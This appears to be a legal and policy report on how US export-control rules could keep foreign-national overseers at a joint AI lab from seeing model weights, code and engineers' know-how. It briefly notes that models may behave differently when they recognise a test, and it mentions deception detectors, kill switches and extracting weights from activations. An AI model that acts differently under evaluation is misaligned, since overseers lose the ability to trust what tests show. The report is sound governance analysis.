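# Export controls and foreign-national AI safety staff: how a host state can bar international overseers from the models they oversee

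## What a deemed export is and why international AI overseers run into one

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, and who may receive them. Governments use them mainly to keep militarily useful technology from rivals and to pursue their foreign policy. Most trade needs no permission, but some requires a licence from the government to send a particular item to a particular recipient, usually on conditions. Under the US deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that foreigner's country, even though nothing crosses a border.

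The rule matters for AI because governments and researchers have begun to propose international bodies to oversee the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. These bodies would employ people of many nationalities, who could do little without seeing how the models work inside. A host state with a deemed-export rule can lawfully deny some of them that access. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic.

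### Licences, items and the engineer in Chicago

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Their legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, and they cover civilian goods as well as "dual-use" items, which have both commercial and military applications. The State Department controls arms exports, the Treasury administers sanctions, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department control nuclear equipment and know-how. An exporter may have to comply with several agencies' rules at once, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

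The EAR cover a very wide range of items but do not often require a licence. They apply to nearly everything located in the United States, whatever its origin, and to US-origin items anywhere in the world, with exclusions for published information and some other categories. To find out whether an item needs a licence, the exporter looks it up on a control list, where each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and a stated reason for control. A chart then shows which countries the item cannot be exported to without a licence for that reason. Sometimes a licence exception, a standing permission written into the EAR, removes the need to apply. The recipient's identity or the intended use can also create a licence requirement, whatever the chart shows.

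Under export controls, an "item" can be a physical good, software or a body of knowledge, and the deemed-export rule treats these differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Deemed Exports Module*, a beginners' course that predates ECRA, explains classification using the example of a robot.

| Kind of item | What it is | In the case of a robot | Can sharing it inside the US be a deemed export? |
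|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity | A physical good | The machine | No |
| Object code | Software in the form a computer runs | The control program as installed | No |
| Source code | Software in the form programmers write and read | The text of that program | Yes |
| Technology | Information needed to develop, produce or use an item | Design drawings, or an engineer's explanation of them | Yes |

Suppose a French engineer works for a robot maker in Chicago. Her employer can let her operate the finished robot without exporting anything. But if a colleague shows her the design drawings of a controlled model, or talks her through them, the firm has made a deemed export to France, even though the drawings stay in Chicago. The firm must first get any licence it would need to post the drawings to Paris. In the training course's example, the know-how for developing the robot required a licence for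 every country except Canada, so her employer would have to apply for one or find a licence exception. If she held a US green card, the firm could show her the drawings without a licence.

US law also covers releases made abroad. If someone in Spain reveals technology subject to the EAR to an Italian, the release counts as a deemed reexport to Italy. Moving a laboratory out of the United States therefore does not by itself solve the problem.

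### Where the rule came from, and the quarrel over it

The rule exists because knowledge given to a person in the United States can easily leave the country with that person, as *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) explained. The report came from the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, a panel of executives, university leaders and former officials that advised the Commerce Secretary. The committee traced the control to the Export Administration Act of 1979, the predecessor of ECRA. The deemed-export concept entered the regulations in 1994, according to Hardy's *Presentation on Deemed Export Controls Slides* (2004).

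No treaty obliged the United States to adopt the rule, so it can tighten, waive or abolish the rule without any other country's agreement. In 2007 the committee described it as a purely American control and reported that allied countries relied largely on visas or did not regulate intangible transfers at all. That description is nearly two decades old and does not show what other host states do today.

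The sharpest dispute began in March 2004, when the Commerce Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported that the rule was too weak and pressed for two changes. The EAR counted information as "use" technology only if it covered all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The Inspector General wanted any one of the six to be enough, which could have required a licence before a foreign student learned to run a controlled instrument. The Inspector General also wanted employers to apply for a licence if a person had been born in a country for which the technology was controlled, whereas BIS went by the person's current citizenship or permanent residence.

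BIS asked for public comment on both ideas in 2005 and received 311 replies, which filled more than a thousand pages according to Physics Today's *Proposed export restrictions alarm US researchers*. Much of the opposition came from universities, whose laboratories depend on foreign students and staff. COGR, an association of research universities, also defended the existing exemption for teaching, arguing that without it universities would have to exclude foreigners from courses or control who entered classrooms. FreightWaves' *Committee begins tackling U.S. deemed export policy* reports that companies also objected, arguing that losing access to knowledgeable foreigners would damage their research. BIS withdrew the proposals in May 2006. On nationality, it reasoned that the allegiance a person declares by taking citizenship or settling permanently matters more than birthplace.

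The advisory committee grew out of that episode and went further than the withdrawal, concluding that the regime no longer served its purpose and that the government should replace it. The committee argued that most of the controlled knowledge was available elsewhere, so a refusal often deprived the United States of a good researcher without hindering an adversary. Awareness of the rules was also uneven, with three companies having filed 54 percent of the applications that the government had recently processed.

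It did acknowledge the risk, though. One of its examples was a foreign scientist with a US doctorate who is the best candidate to lead a commercial project in which the Pentagon sees military uses. The project suffers if licence conditions keep the scientist from part of the work, but if the scientist sees everything, nothing stops them from later moving home and talking to a foreign manufacturer.

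The committee proposed building high walls around small fields, so that controls would cover only technologies with serious military consequences. It also proposed a class of "Trusted Entities", approved and audited organisations inside which people and knowledge could move without a separate licence for each person. An international safety body would find this attractive, but the committee reserved it for information without truly significant military consequence, a test frontier AI might well have failed. The argument about availability elsewhere doesn't carry over easily either, because only the lab can supply its unreleased model, even though that model may have rivals. The universities' case against the rule is therefore weaker for frontier models, and overseers need arguments of their own. The rule survived its critics, and the regulations in force in April 2026 still treat a release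 inside the United States as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

### A joint lab and the people who watch it

The overseers in this report would work for a safety authority, a multinational body inside a joint AI lab. The authority would be separate from the teams that build the models and entitled to examine their work. Several states would fund and govern the lab, which would be located in one of them, the host state, and subject to its law.

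No joint frontier lab of this kind is operating as of December 2026. The closest is the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture that European countries have agreed to set up with more than €1 billion in initial funding. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Political interest in shared oversight has grown. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), issued that November, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

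Detailed designs for multinational AI projects offer little guidance on who may see what. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) proposed a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing capacity but too little of either to reach the frontier alone. They acknowledged that multinational frontier development has no direct precedent and borrowed from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Recruitment is central to their plan. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and the partnership would "call home" as many as it could. Yet they set no rule on staff nationality. They also assumed continued access to advanced computing hardware, much of which US companies sell, so the partnership would not be fully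 independent of US law.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a US-led project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. It defines AGI as AI able to do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and host half the computing capacity. To guard against the host seizing the project, every founding government would have access to kill switches for the data centres and hold part of the encrypted model weights. The paper also lists a ban on their own citizens working on US-based projects among the threats that other countries could make in negotiations. It includes no safeguard for the reverse case, in which the United States lets foreigners into the building but forbids them to look at the model, and a kill switch would be a poor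 remedy for that.

Other proposals focus on oversight itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) called for a separate risk-monitoring team and a board of technical experts with binding authority over decisions such as training a new model. In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) looked to the governance of the highest-security biological laboratories. The joint US-Chinese lab discussed in Goldstein and Salib's *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) would raise the nationality question in its most difficult form, since Chinese citizens would almost certainly have to be involved in overseeing it.

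The overseers would query the models as any customer does, giving them tasks and watching the answers, but they would also want unreleased versions and versions without the usual safeguards. Answers alone can mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The staff would therefore also inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, and the internal activity those weights produce as it works on a task. Labs guard the weights closely because the weights and the model's code are together enough to run a copy.

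Overseers would also read the training code and the logs of training runs to learn what behaviour the lab had rewarded and what had gone wrong. They would question the engineers too, because much of what matters in a lab is never written down. In terms of the Chicago example, a customer operates the robot, while an overseer asks for the drawings and an afternoon with the person who made them. The deemed-export rule restricts access to the drawings more tightly than operation of the machine, so it most restricts the access that oversight most depends on.

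### Ten staff members and four questions

An invented authority makes the problem easier to follow. It has ten technical staff:

- three US citizens
- an Indian citizen with US permanent residence
- a Briton
- a Japanese citizen
- a Brazilian
- a Chinese citizen
- a dual national of France and Iran, whose French citizenship is the more recent
- a Canadian official, seconded for six months

In the first case, they work in a lab in the United States. The deemed-export rule does not restrict what the lab may show the three Americans or the Indian permanent resident, but it can restrict what the lab may show the other six. If the lab needed a licence for all six and the government refused, the authority would still have four people at work, but the other member governments would be relying on three of the host's citizens and one of its permanent residents to tell them whether the model was safe.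 The details of the rule also matter. If BIS had adopted the Inspector General's approach in 2006, the dual national's Iranian nationality might have determined how the rule applied to that person.

The BIS training course tells exporters to begin with four facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. For a deemed export the destination follows from the recipient's nationality or residence, so those two merge. A new difficulty takes the empty place, because it is often unclear whether a person sitting at a screen has received anything at all. A safety authority therefore has to work through four questions, in this order:

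1. **The item.** Do the EAR control these weights, this code or this know-how?
2. **The release.** Does the planned form of access reveal technology or source code?
3. **The person.** Is the recipient a foreign person, and of which country?
4. **The authorisation.** Does a licence, a licence exception or some other exemption cover the access, and what happens if the government refuses or withdraws it?

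All ten can carry on if the item needs no licence for any destination or recipient, or if the access reveals nothing that the rule covers. Otherwise, the permission each person needs depends on their nationality and residence, so the Briton and the Chinese citizen may need different permissions to keep reading the same file at the same desk.

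## Finding out whether model weights, code and know-how are controlled

As of December 2026, no entry on the US control list names model weights. The one entry that did, ECCN 4E091, came off the list on 19 November 2026, and it never covered training code or what a lab's engineers know. A safety authority still cannot assume that its staff may read everything, because BIS can control an unlisted item by letter, and older entries written for chips, hacking tools, encryption and pathogens may cover some of what overseers find in a lab's files.

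The lab has to classify each kind of material separately, because its weights, its code and its test records may get different answers. The questions come in this order:

1. Do the EAR apply to the item at all?
2. Does it fall outside them as published information or fundamental research?
3. Does an entry on the control list describe it?
4. If not, has BIS imposed a licence requirement by another route?

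### Published information and fundamental research

Model weights, code and know-how at a lab in the United States nearly always come under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). However, the EAR cover information only if it counts as "technology", meaning that someone needs it to develop, produce or use an item. A table showing how often a model passed a test probably doesn't count, even if the model's answers on the test do.

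Published information is outside the EAR. Under § 734.7, information or software counts as published once the public can get it, for instance from an open website, and pass it on without restriction. A lab that posts its weights for anyone to download therefore lets all ten of the authority's staff study them. Publishing the weights is no remedy for a dangerous model, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

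Universities rely on the exclusion for fundamental research in § 734.8 of the EAR. It covers technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics, provided the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. A frontier lab that keeps its training methods secret cannot claim the exclusion for those methods. Overseers writing an open paper about a model's behaviour might claim it for their findings, but it doesn't cover controlled technology that the lab gives them for the research, which could include the model's weights.

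Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list are designated EAR99, and most exports of them need no licence. A lab in doubt can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to classify an item, but under the bureau's regulations nobody may rely on a classification as a ruling that the item is subject to the EAR.

### ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights

BIS created 4E091 in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It remains the only list entry the United States has written for model weights and is the obvious starting point for any successor.

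According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the entry covered the weights, or "parameters", of any AI model trained with 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) or more operations. BIS chose the threshold because models below it were already available from foreign sources and stored around the world, so controlling them would have achieved little.

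The letter E in the code classed the entry as technology, which mattered because the deemed-export rule does not cover software in the form a computer runs. Yet the same document describes AI models as software programs. Now that the entry is gone, no regulation specifies whether a file of weights is technology or software, so a lab could argue that giving a foreign national access to the weights is not a deemed export.

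To show how to count operations, BIS used a simple, densely connected network. For each piece of training data, the network needs two operations per parameter to produce an output and four more to work out the correction. Training a model with N parameters on D pieces of data therefore takes 6 × N × D operations. Later rounds of training also count, but collecting and cleaning the data does not.

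Suppose a lab trains two models, A and B, with 500 billion parameters each. It trains A on 30 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, and B on 40 trillion. The formula gives 9 × 10^25 operations for A and 1.2 × 10^26 for B, so the entry would have controlled only B's weights, even though the two models might perform almost identically.

The rule on machine-generated training data could have changed the result for A. It applied if more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data that a single other model had generated. The lab then had to add to the model's total the operations spent generating the data and, if the generating model was unpublished, the operations spent training it. If B had generated a fifth of A's training text, A's total would have been at least 2.1 × 10^26 operations.

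BIS exempted the published weights of open models, however much computing had gone into them. It also exempted a private model built by training an open one further, unless the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the list entry is the operative text.) For example, a lab could take an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, add 3 × 10^25 of its own and keep the result private without it being controlled. If the lab added 10^26, the result would be controlled.

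The threshold could also rise. The entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. BIS saw no point in controlling a closed model when a better one was free to download. If matching the best open model had come to require 2 × 10^26 operations, B would have fallen outside the entry along with A.

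### Who could have seen controlled weights

The entry required a licence for exports to every country, but BIS treated applicants differently depending on where they or their ultimate parent had their headquarters. It favoured the United States and 18 partners: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In the introduction to the rule, BIS promised a presumption of approval for these destinations, and a licence exception covered many exports to organisations headquartered there. BIS would presume denial for organisations headquartered anywhere else. It reasoned that a single diversion could be irreversible, because anyone who obtained the weights could copy them without limit.

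For staff inside a lab, the most important provision was an exemption in § 742.6(a)(13), which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regional stability* section in June 2026. The licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports to "permanent regular employees" of an entity headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there. The exemption applied regardless of the employee's nationality, so a US lab could have shown the weights to a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff without a licence from BIS.

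But overseers work for the safety authority, not the lab, so the exemption would have depended on where the authority had its headquarters. If it had been based in Washington or London, its British, Japanese, Brazilian, Chinese and French-Iranian staff could all have qualified. The Canadian official, on loan for six months, would have had trouble qualifying as a permanent employee, despite coming from one of the closest US allies. None of the six would have qualified if the authority had been based in Geneva or Vienna, where many international organisations have their seats, because neither Switzerland nor Austria was on the list. The authority would also have faced the presumption of denial when it applied for licences.

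### How the entry ended

BIS never enforced 4E091. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before exporters had to comply. But the Commerce Department told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until formal rulemaking was complete (GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The related § 734.9(l), which applied the entry to certain weights trained abroad, was therefore still in the regulations in April 2026.

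For 18 months, labs were subject to a control that the government had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury still advised companies to assess their exposure, because ECRA allows five years for bringing a case.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the repeal included 4E091. Without that entry, § 734.9(l) has nothing to apply to. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule, but for now model weights are not on the control list.

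### What a count of operations misses

A successor to 4E091 that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some of the models that most need oversight, because the number of operations doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in the 2025 rule that developers of closed models had used unpublished advances in algorithms to get more capability from the same computing power. Model A in the example above could easily be the more dangerous of the two if the lab had trained it by a better method.

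BIS partly anticipated this problem. It called computing power a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. The rule on machine-written data might also have brought some smaller models back under control. Even so, a safety authority cannot assume the government will leave a model alone just because it was trained with modest computing power, since officials worried about what the model can do have other powers.

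### Controlling a model that is not on the list

The quickest of these powers is the is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS send one for any item subject to the regulations, whether or not it is on the control list, when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users or serve military-intelligence purposes in countries such as China and Russia.

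ECRA provides a second basis in 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security, including by informing a person that a licence is required. The department cited both provisions when it imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

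Whether these powers extend to an AI model is open to dispute. ECRA defines technology by what the information is necessary for, and Mayer Brown observed that the June letter did not identify this for these models. The 2025 rule had covered weights but did not address whether a whole model is technology. The EAR's definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but it plainly was not written with AI in mind. BIS has a better argument that weights are technology than that a whole model is, since nobody can produce a working copy of a model without its weights. A court might accept that argument, and an authority whose staff had lost access would have to wait for the ruling.

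A third route, slower and more public, is the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items that the list does not yet describe. To use it, the Commerce Department needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, and it must find either that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy justifies control. The item then appears in a published supplement to the regulations. If BIS does not move it to a permanent entry within a year, it reverts to EAR99. BIS can extend the listing twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant group of cooperating states. It can extend the listing further only if a senior official decides that national security or foreign policy requires it.

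Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use the 0Y521 series to set common technical criteria for models of concern, instead of writing to companies one at a time. An authority could plan around a listing more easily because its terms would be published, whereas a letter goes to the lab and the overseers may first hear of it when their accounts stop working. A listing would also affect different countries. Under the rules in force in June 2026, items in this series needed a licence for every destination except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The Briton and the Canadian could have kept working, while their Japanese, Brazilian, Chinese and French-Iranian colleagues waited for licences.

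### Code, logs and test results

Ordinary training code, the logs of a training run and an engineer's account of why it failed match no entry on the control list. BIS did not control them even in 2025, when its rules were strictest. It reasoned that model architectures and supporting code were often public or easy to reconstruct, and of little use to an adversary without the weights. Overseers of any nationality can read this material without a licence unless BIS sends a letter requiring one.

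The exceptions come from subjects the lab happens to deal with. Four of them are likely to come up in safety work.

| What an overseer might read | Entry that could cover it | What could keep it outside or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Design know-how for advanced AI chips, at a lab that develops its own | 3E001 and 4E001 | An exemption for deemed exports from the regional-stability licence rules, in the June 2026 text |
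| Transcripts in which a model builds a working attack on a computer | 4E001.c, technology for developing "intrusion software" | Exclusions for vulnerability disclosure and for responding to cyber incidents |
| Tests of the encryption that protects the weights | 5E002, which expressly includes technical data from evaluations | Prior publication of the same information |
| A model's instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen | 1E001, technology for listed pathogens and toxins | Prior publication of the same information |

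Chips are a smaller obstacle because the main US licence rules for advanced AI chips exempted deemed exports in the June 2026 text, even though the United States restricts sales of these chips more heavily than almost any other civilian product. The exemption was narrower for some chip know-how, such as technology to make gate-all-around transistors, a recent design, where it excluded people whose latest citizenship or permanent residence was in China or certain other countries. The authority's Chinese engineer could have needed a licence to read a file on that technology, but the French-Iranian colleague could have read it without one because the French citizenship is the more recent.

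The entry on intrusion software causes more trouble, because testing whether a model can hack is central to an overseer's job. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure protects people who report a flaw to whoever is responsible for fixing it, or who analyse it with them. Overseers measuring how well a model attacks are not obviously doing either. They could strengthen their claim to the exclusion by reporting every flaw the model finds, but it still would not clearly cover the rest of the transcript, including the techniques the model used to get in.

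### When a model's answers are themselves controlled

The hacking and pathogen transcripts raise the more general possibility that a model can create controlled technology by answering a question. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the legal definitions depend on what the information is useful for, regardless of who or what produced it. The law should therefore, on this argument, treat a guidance system schematic from a chatbot like one from a stolen file, since both are equally useful to an adversary.

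The article reports that the Law Reform Institute tested this with a specialist in the State Department's arms-export rules. They put straightforward questions to publicly available models from four leading US developers, without using tricks to get past the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapons. But nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right, and the test concerned the arms rules, not the EAR. The test is evidence that models can produce such information, but not of how often they do.

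Models learn largely from public text, and published information is exempt, so many of their answers will be exempt too, as Just Security concedes. Others may not be, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and a reply to one user is not itself a publication. Just Security's argument is strong on the definitions but a much weaker guide to daily practice. When the article appeared, neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs, and classifying a single technical answer can take an expert hours.

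Safety staff are more exposed than ordinary users because they work with unreleased models that may lack the usual safeguards, and they deliberately ask for the most dangerous answers a model can give. If the argument is right, a lab could commit a violation when its model answers a foreign overseer's question, even though the weights are not on any control list. The article recommends a technology control plan, which universities and defence firms already use, with logging, staff screening, training and restricted access. An authority could apply the same idea by having its three Americans and its Indian permanent resident run the riskiest biology and hacking tests, then giving the other six the scores.

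## Deciding which forms of access count as a release

Even when BIS controls a model, the deemed-export rule restricts a foreign overseer in the United States only if the overseer's access counts as a release. Reading the lab's training code clearly counts, and so does listening to an engineer explain how the lab built the model. Typing questions into the finished model probably does not, although the Commerce Department took the opposite view in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

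A release needs a licence only if the item does, and ordinary training code usually does not. But once BIS controls an item, the form of access determines which overseers need permission.

### Revealing technology

The EAR sets out the deemed-export rule in § 734.13 but defines "release" in § 734.15. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item, visual or otherwise, reveals it, or when someone passes it on in a spoken or written exchange.

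An inspection that reveals nothing is not a release, so a foreign overseer can walk past the servers that run a model. In a 2016 rule quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" is not one either. If an overseer has permission to open a folder of source code but never opens it, no release has occurred.

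The deemed-export rule excludes object code, so a lab can give a Japanese overseer in California a ready-to-run program without making a deemed export, whatever the program does. The exclusion doesn't apply if the overseer is in Tokyo, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export.

### Encrypted files, passwords and keys

Section 734.18 lets a lab send or store technology and software in encrypted form, even across a border, without making an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets four conditions:

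- The material is unclassified.
- The encryption is end-to-end, so the material stays unreadable between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party has the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a US federal standard, FIPS 140-2, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the material in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

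These conditions suit a plan like Forethought's, in which each founding government would hold part of the encrypted weights. Storing a part in Britain or Japan would not count as an export by the lab, but storing one in China would.

To use the encrypted material it holds, a government needs a password or decryption key. Under § 734.19 of the EAR, anyone who hands one over knowing that an unauthorised release will follow needs an authorisation comparable to the one for the material itself. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a lab can't avoid the rule by not asking what a password will be used for.

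The person who receives the password may be responsible too, because § 734.15 covers releases "to yourself". If an administrator sends the Brazilian overseer the password to a folder of controlled source code and the overseer opens the folder, both may have needed an authorisation.

### Eight things an overseer does

The regulations do not mention prompts, activations or fine-tuning (training a finished model further on chosen examples), so most of the answers below are inferences from the rule's wording. They assume a foreign overseer working in the United States with unpublished material.

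| What the overseer does | Is it a release? | Reason | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts the model through an interface | Probably not | The weights and code stay on the lab's servers | Fairly sure, though Commerce disagrees |
| Reads output probabilities | Probably not, if the lab shows only a few for each word | Complete lists can expose part of the model's last layer | Moderately sure |
| Fine-tunes the model through an interface | Probably not | The lab's servers change the weights, and the overseer never sees them | Moderately sure |
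| Views internal activations | Probably, for raw recordings in bulk; probably not, for charts and summaries | Raw recordings can let someone calculate the weights | Unsure |
| Handles weights in a secure room | Probably | A locked room prevents copying but still allows inspection | Fairly sure, if weights count as technology |
| Reads training code | Yes | The rule names source code | Very sure |
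| Reads training logs | Often | Settings and failed attempts can teach a developer how to train a similar model | Moderately sure; it depends on the log |
| Interviews engineers | Yes, if they explain how they built the model | The rule names spoken exchanges | Very sure |

Output probabilities are riskier than they look. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. It computes the scores by multiplying an internal list of numbers, *h*, by a matrix of weights, *W*:

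scores = *W* × *h*

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and *h* has 8,000 numbers. However many lists of scores an overseer collects, only about 8,000 can be independent, and the rest are combinations of those. The overseer can count the independent lists to learn the model's width, which labs often keep secret. The overseer can also use the lists to work out *W*, up to an unknown change of coordinates. A lab can make this much harder by showing only the few most likely tokens.

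Activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it works, can reveal far more. Researchers study them to infer what the model is doing internally. If an overseer records the numbers entering and leaving one of the model's weight matrices, about 8,000 independent pairs are enough to solve for the matrix, apart from rounding errors. The model produces a pair for every token it reads, so a single 8,000-token document could be enough. With recordings from every layer, the overseer could rebuild much of the model.

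This is impossible with a chart or the output of a detector that reports how strongly the activations suggest deception. A lab can therefore reduce the legal risk by keeping the raw recordings on its own servers and showing foreign staff only the results.

The same approach might work for weights, since nobody learns much by looking at 500 billion numbers. A lab could argue that it reveals no technology to overseers if they work in a room where they run only approved programs on the weights and see only the output. This argument weakens as overseers gain freedom to write their own programs. According to the Harvard Law Review, direct access to weights is probably a release, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls.

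Whether interviews and logs count as releases depends on their content. An engineer who says that the lab skipped a safety test has revealed a management failure but no technology. If the engineer also explains which training method the test was meant to check, and how that method works, the conversation may be a release.

### How BIS treated remote use before 2026

Over several years, BIS told companies in three advisory opinions that using a computer or program remotely is not in itself an export. These opinions are letters in which BIS answers a company's questions about the rules.

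The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that cloud computing, in which customers run their own programs on rented machines, is outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider therefore need not ask about customers' nationality. But the bureau warned that unpublished manuals, instructions and consulting on how to use the service count as technology. That warning could apply to a lab engineer who teaches foreign overseers to use an unpublished testing tool, even if using the tool is not an export.

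Under another limit in the same opinion, Americans need a licence for any service that they know will directly assist in making missiles or chemical or biological weapons, even if the service is outside the EAR. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon is different from helping to make one, but a lab that lets foreign staff test a model that lacks safeguards has good reason to record the purpose of each test.

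In 2011 BIS concluded that a cloud provider makes no deemed export when its foreign network administrator screens controlled technology that customers have uploaded, because the provider is not an "exporter". *Once More Unto the Breach* (Export Law Blog, 2011), which quotes this conclusion, objects that anyone who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, whether or not they export anything in the ordinary sense. The objection seems right. Even if it is wrong, a lab would be unwise to rely on BIS's opinion, because the controlled material in a lab's files belongs to the lab, not to a customer.

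The opinion closest to AI is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), issued after a company asked about customers who use an application in the cloud without downloading it. According to the opinion, this involves no export of software, so foreign government users could run certain encryption programs on a US server without the licence they might have needed for a copy. That is encouraging for an authority made up of governments, though BIS added that such use might still export technology.

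These opinions are limited as precedents because BIS wrote each for one company and warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. They also cover only the EAR. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that no other main US export agency had issued formal guidance on cloud computing. Even so, industry has widely relied on the three opinions, and they were still on the BIS website in June 2026, as Mayer Brown pointed out.

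Labs also need to check whether their interface loads software onto the user's computer. Some cloud services do this without the user noticing, and the National Law Review warned that it is a transmission of software under the EAR. This would matter most for overseers who log in from abroad, since the object-code exclusion would not protect the lab in that case.

The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips leaves most of the older position in place. It requires a licence to export the chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule materially narrows the old exemption without entirely overturning it. Because the rule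 depends on where a company is headquartered, the authority's Chinese engineer would not trigger it by running experiments if the authority is based in Washington or Geneva.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* listed no action after the bill reached the Senate on 13 January. A separate version, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors and went to the same committee.

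The two bills would affect overseers very differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would cover any foreign person's access, over a network, to an item in another location if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. An overseer sitting in the lab would be using the model remotely if it ran on servers in another state. The bill could therefore apply to all six of the authority's staff who are foreign persons.

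The Senate bill is narrower. It covers people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who use items on the control list through cloud infrastructure, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office. The British, Japanese, Brazilian and Canadian staff members could carry on, but the Chinese engineer might not be able to, and the French-Iranian's position would depend on how officials applied the definition. Model weights are no longer on the list, but advanced AI chips are, so the bill might still cover using a model that runs on those chips.

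Both bills suggest that BIS lacks this power today. McCormick said so about foreigners who train models on US chips remotely, and Mayer Brown infers the same about access to models. The bills are some evidence for this, but legislators also pass laws to remove doubt, and a bill that only one chamber has passed can't settle what the existing statute means.

### Distillation and the comparison with object code

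In its June letter, Commerce treated access to the models through an API, the interface that connects customers' programs to a model, as a release. Mayer Brown observed that the department appeared to assume it already had the power the House bill would grant. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to defend its position by citing distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Commerce would argue that if foreigners can copy a model this way, giving them access amounts to giving them the model.

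Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' capabilities. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that members of both parties want federal guidance on countering such extraction.

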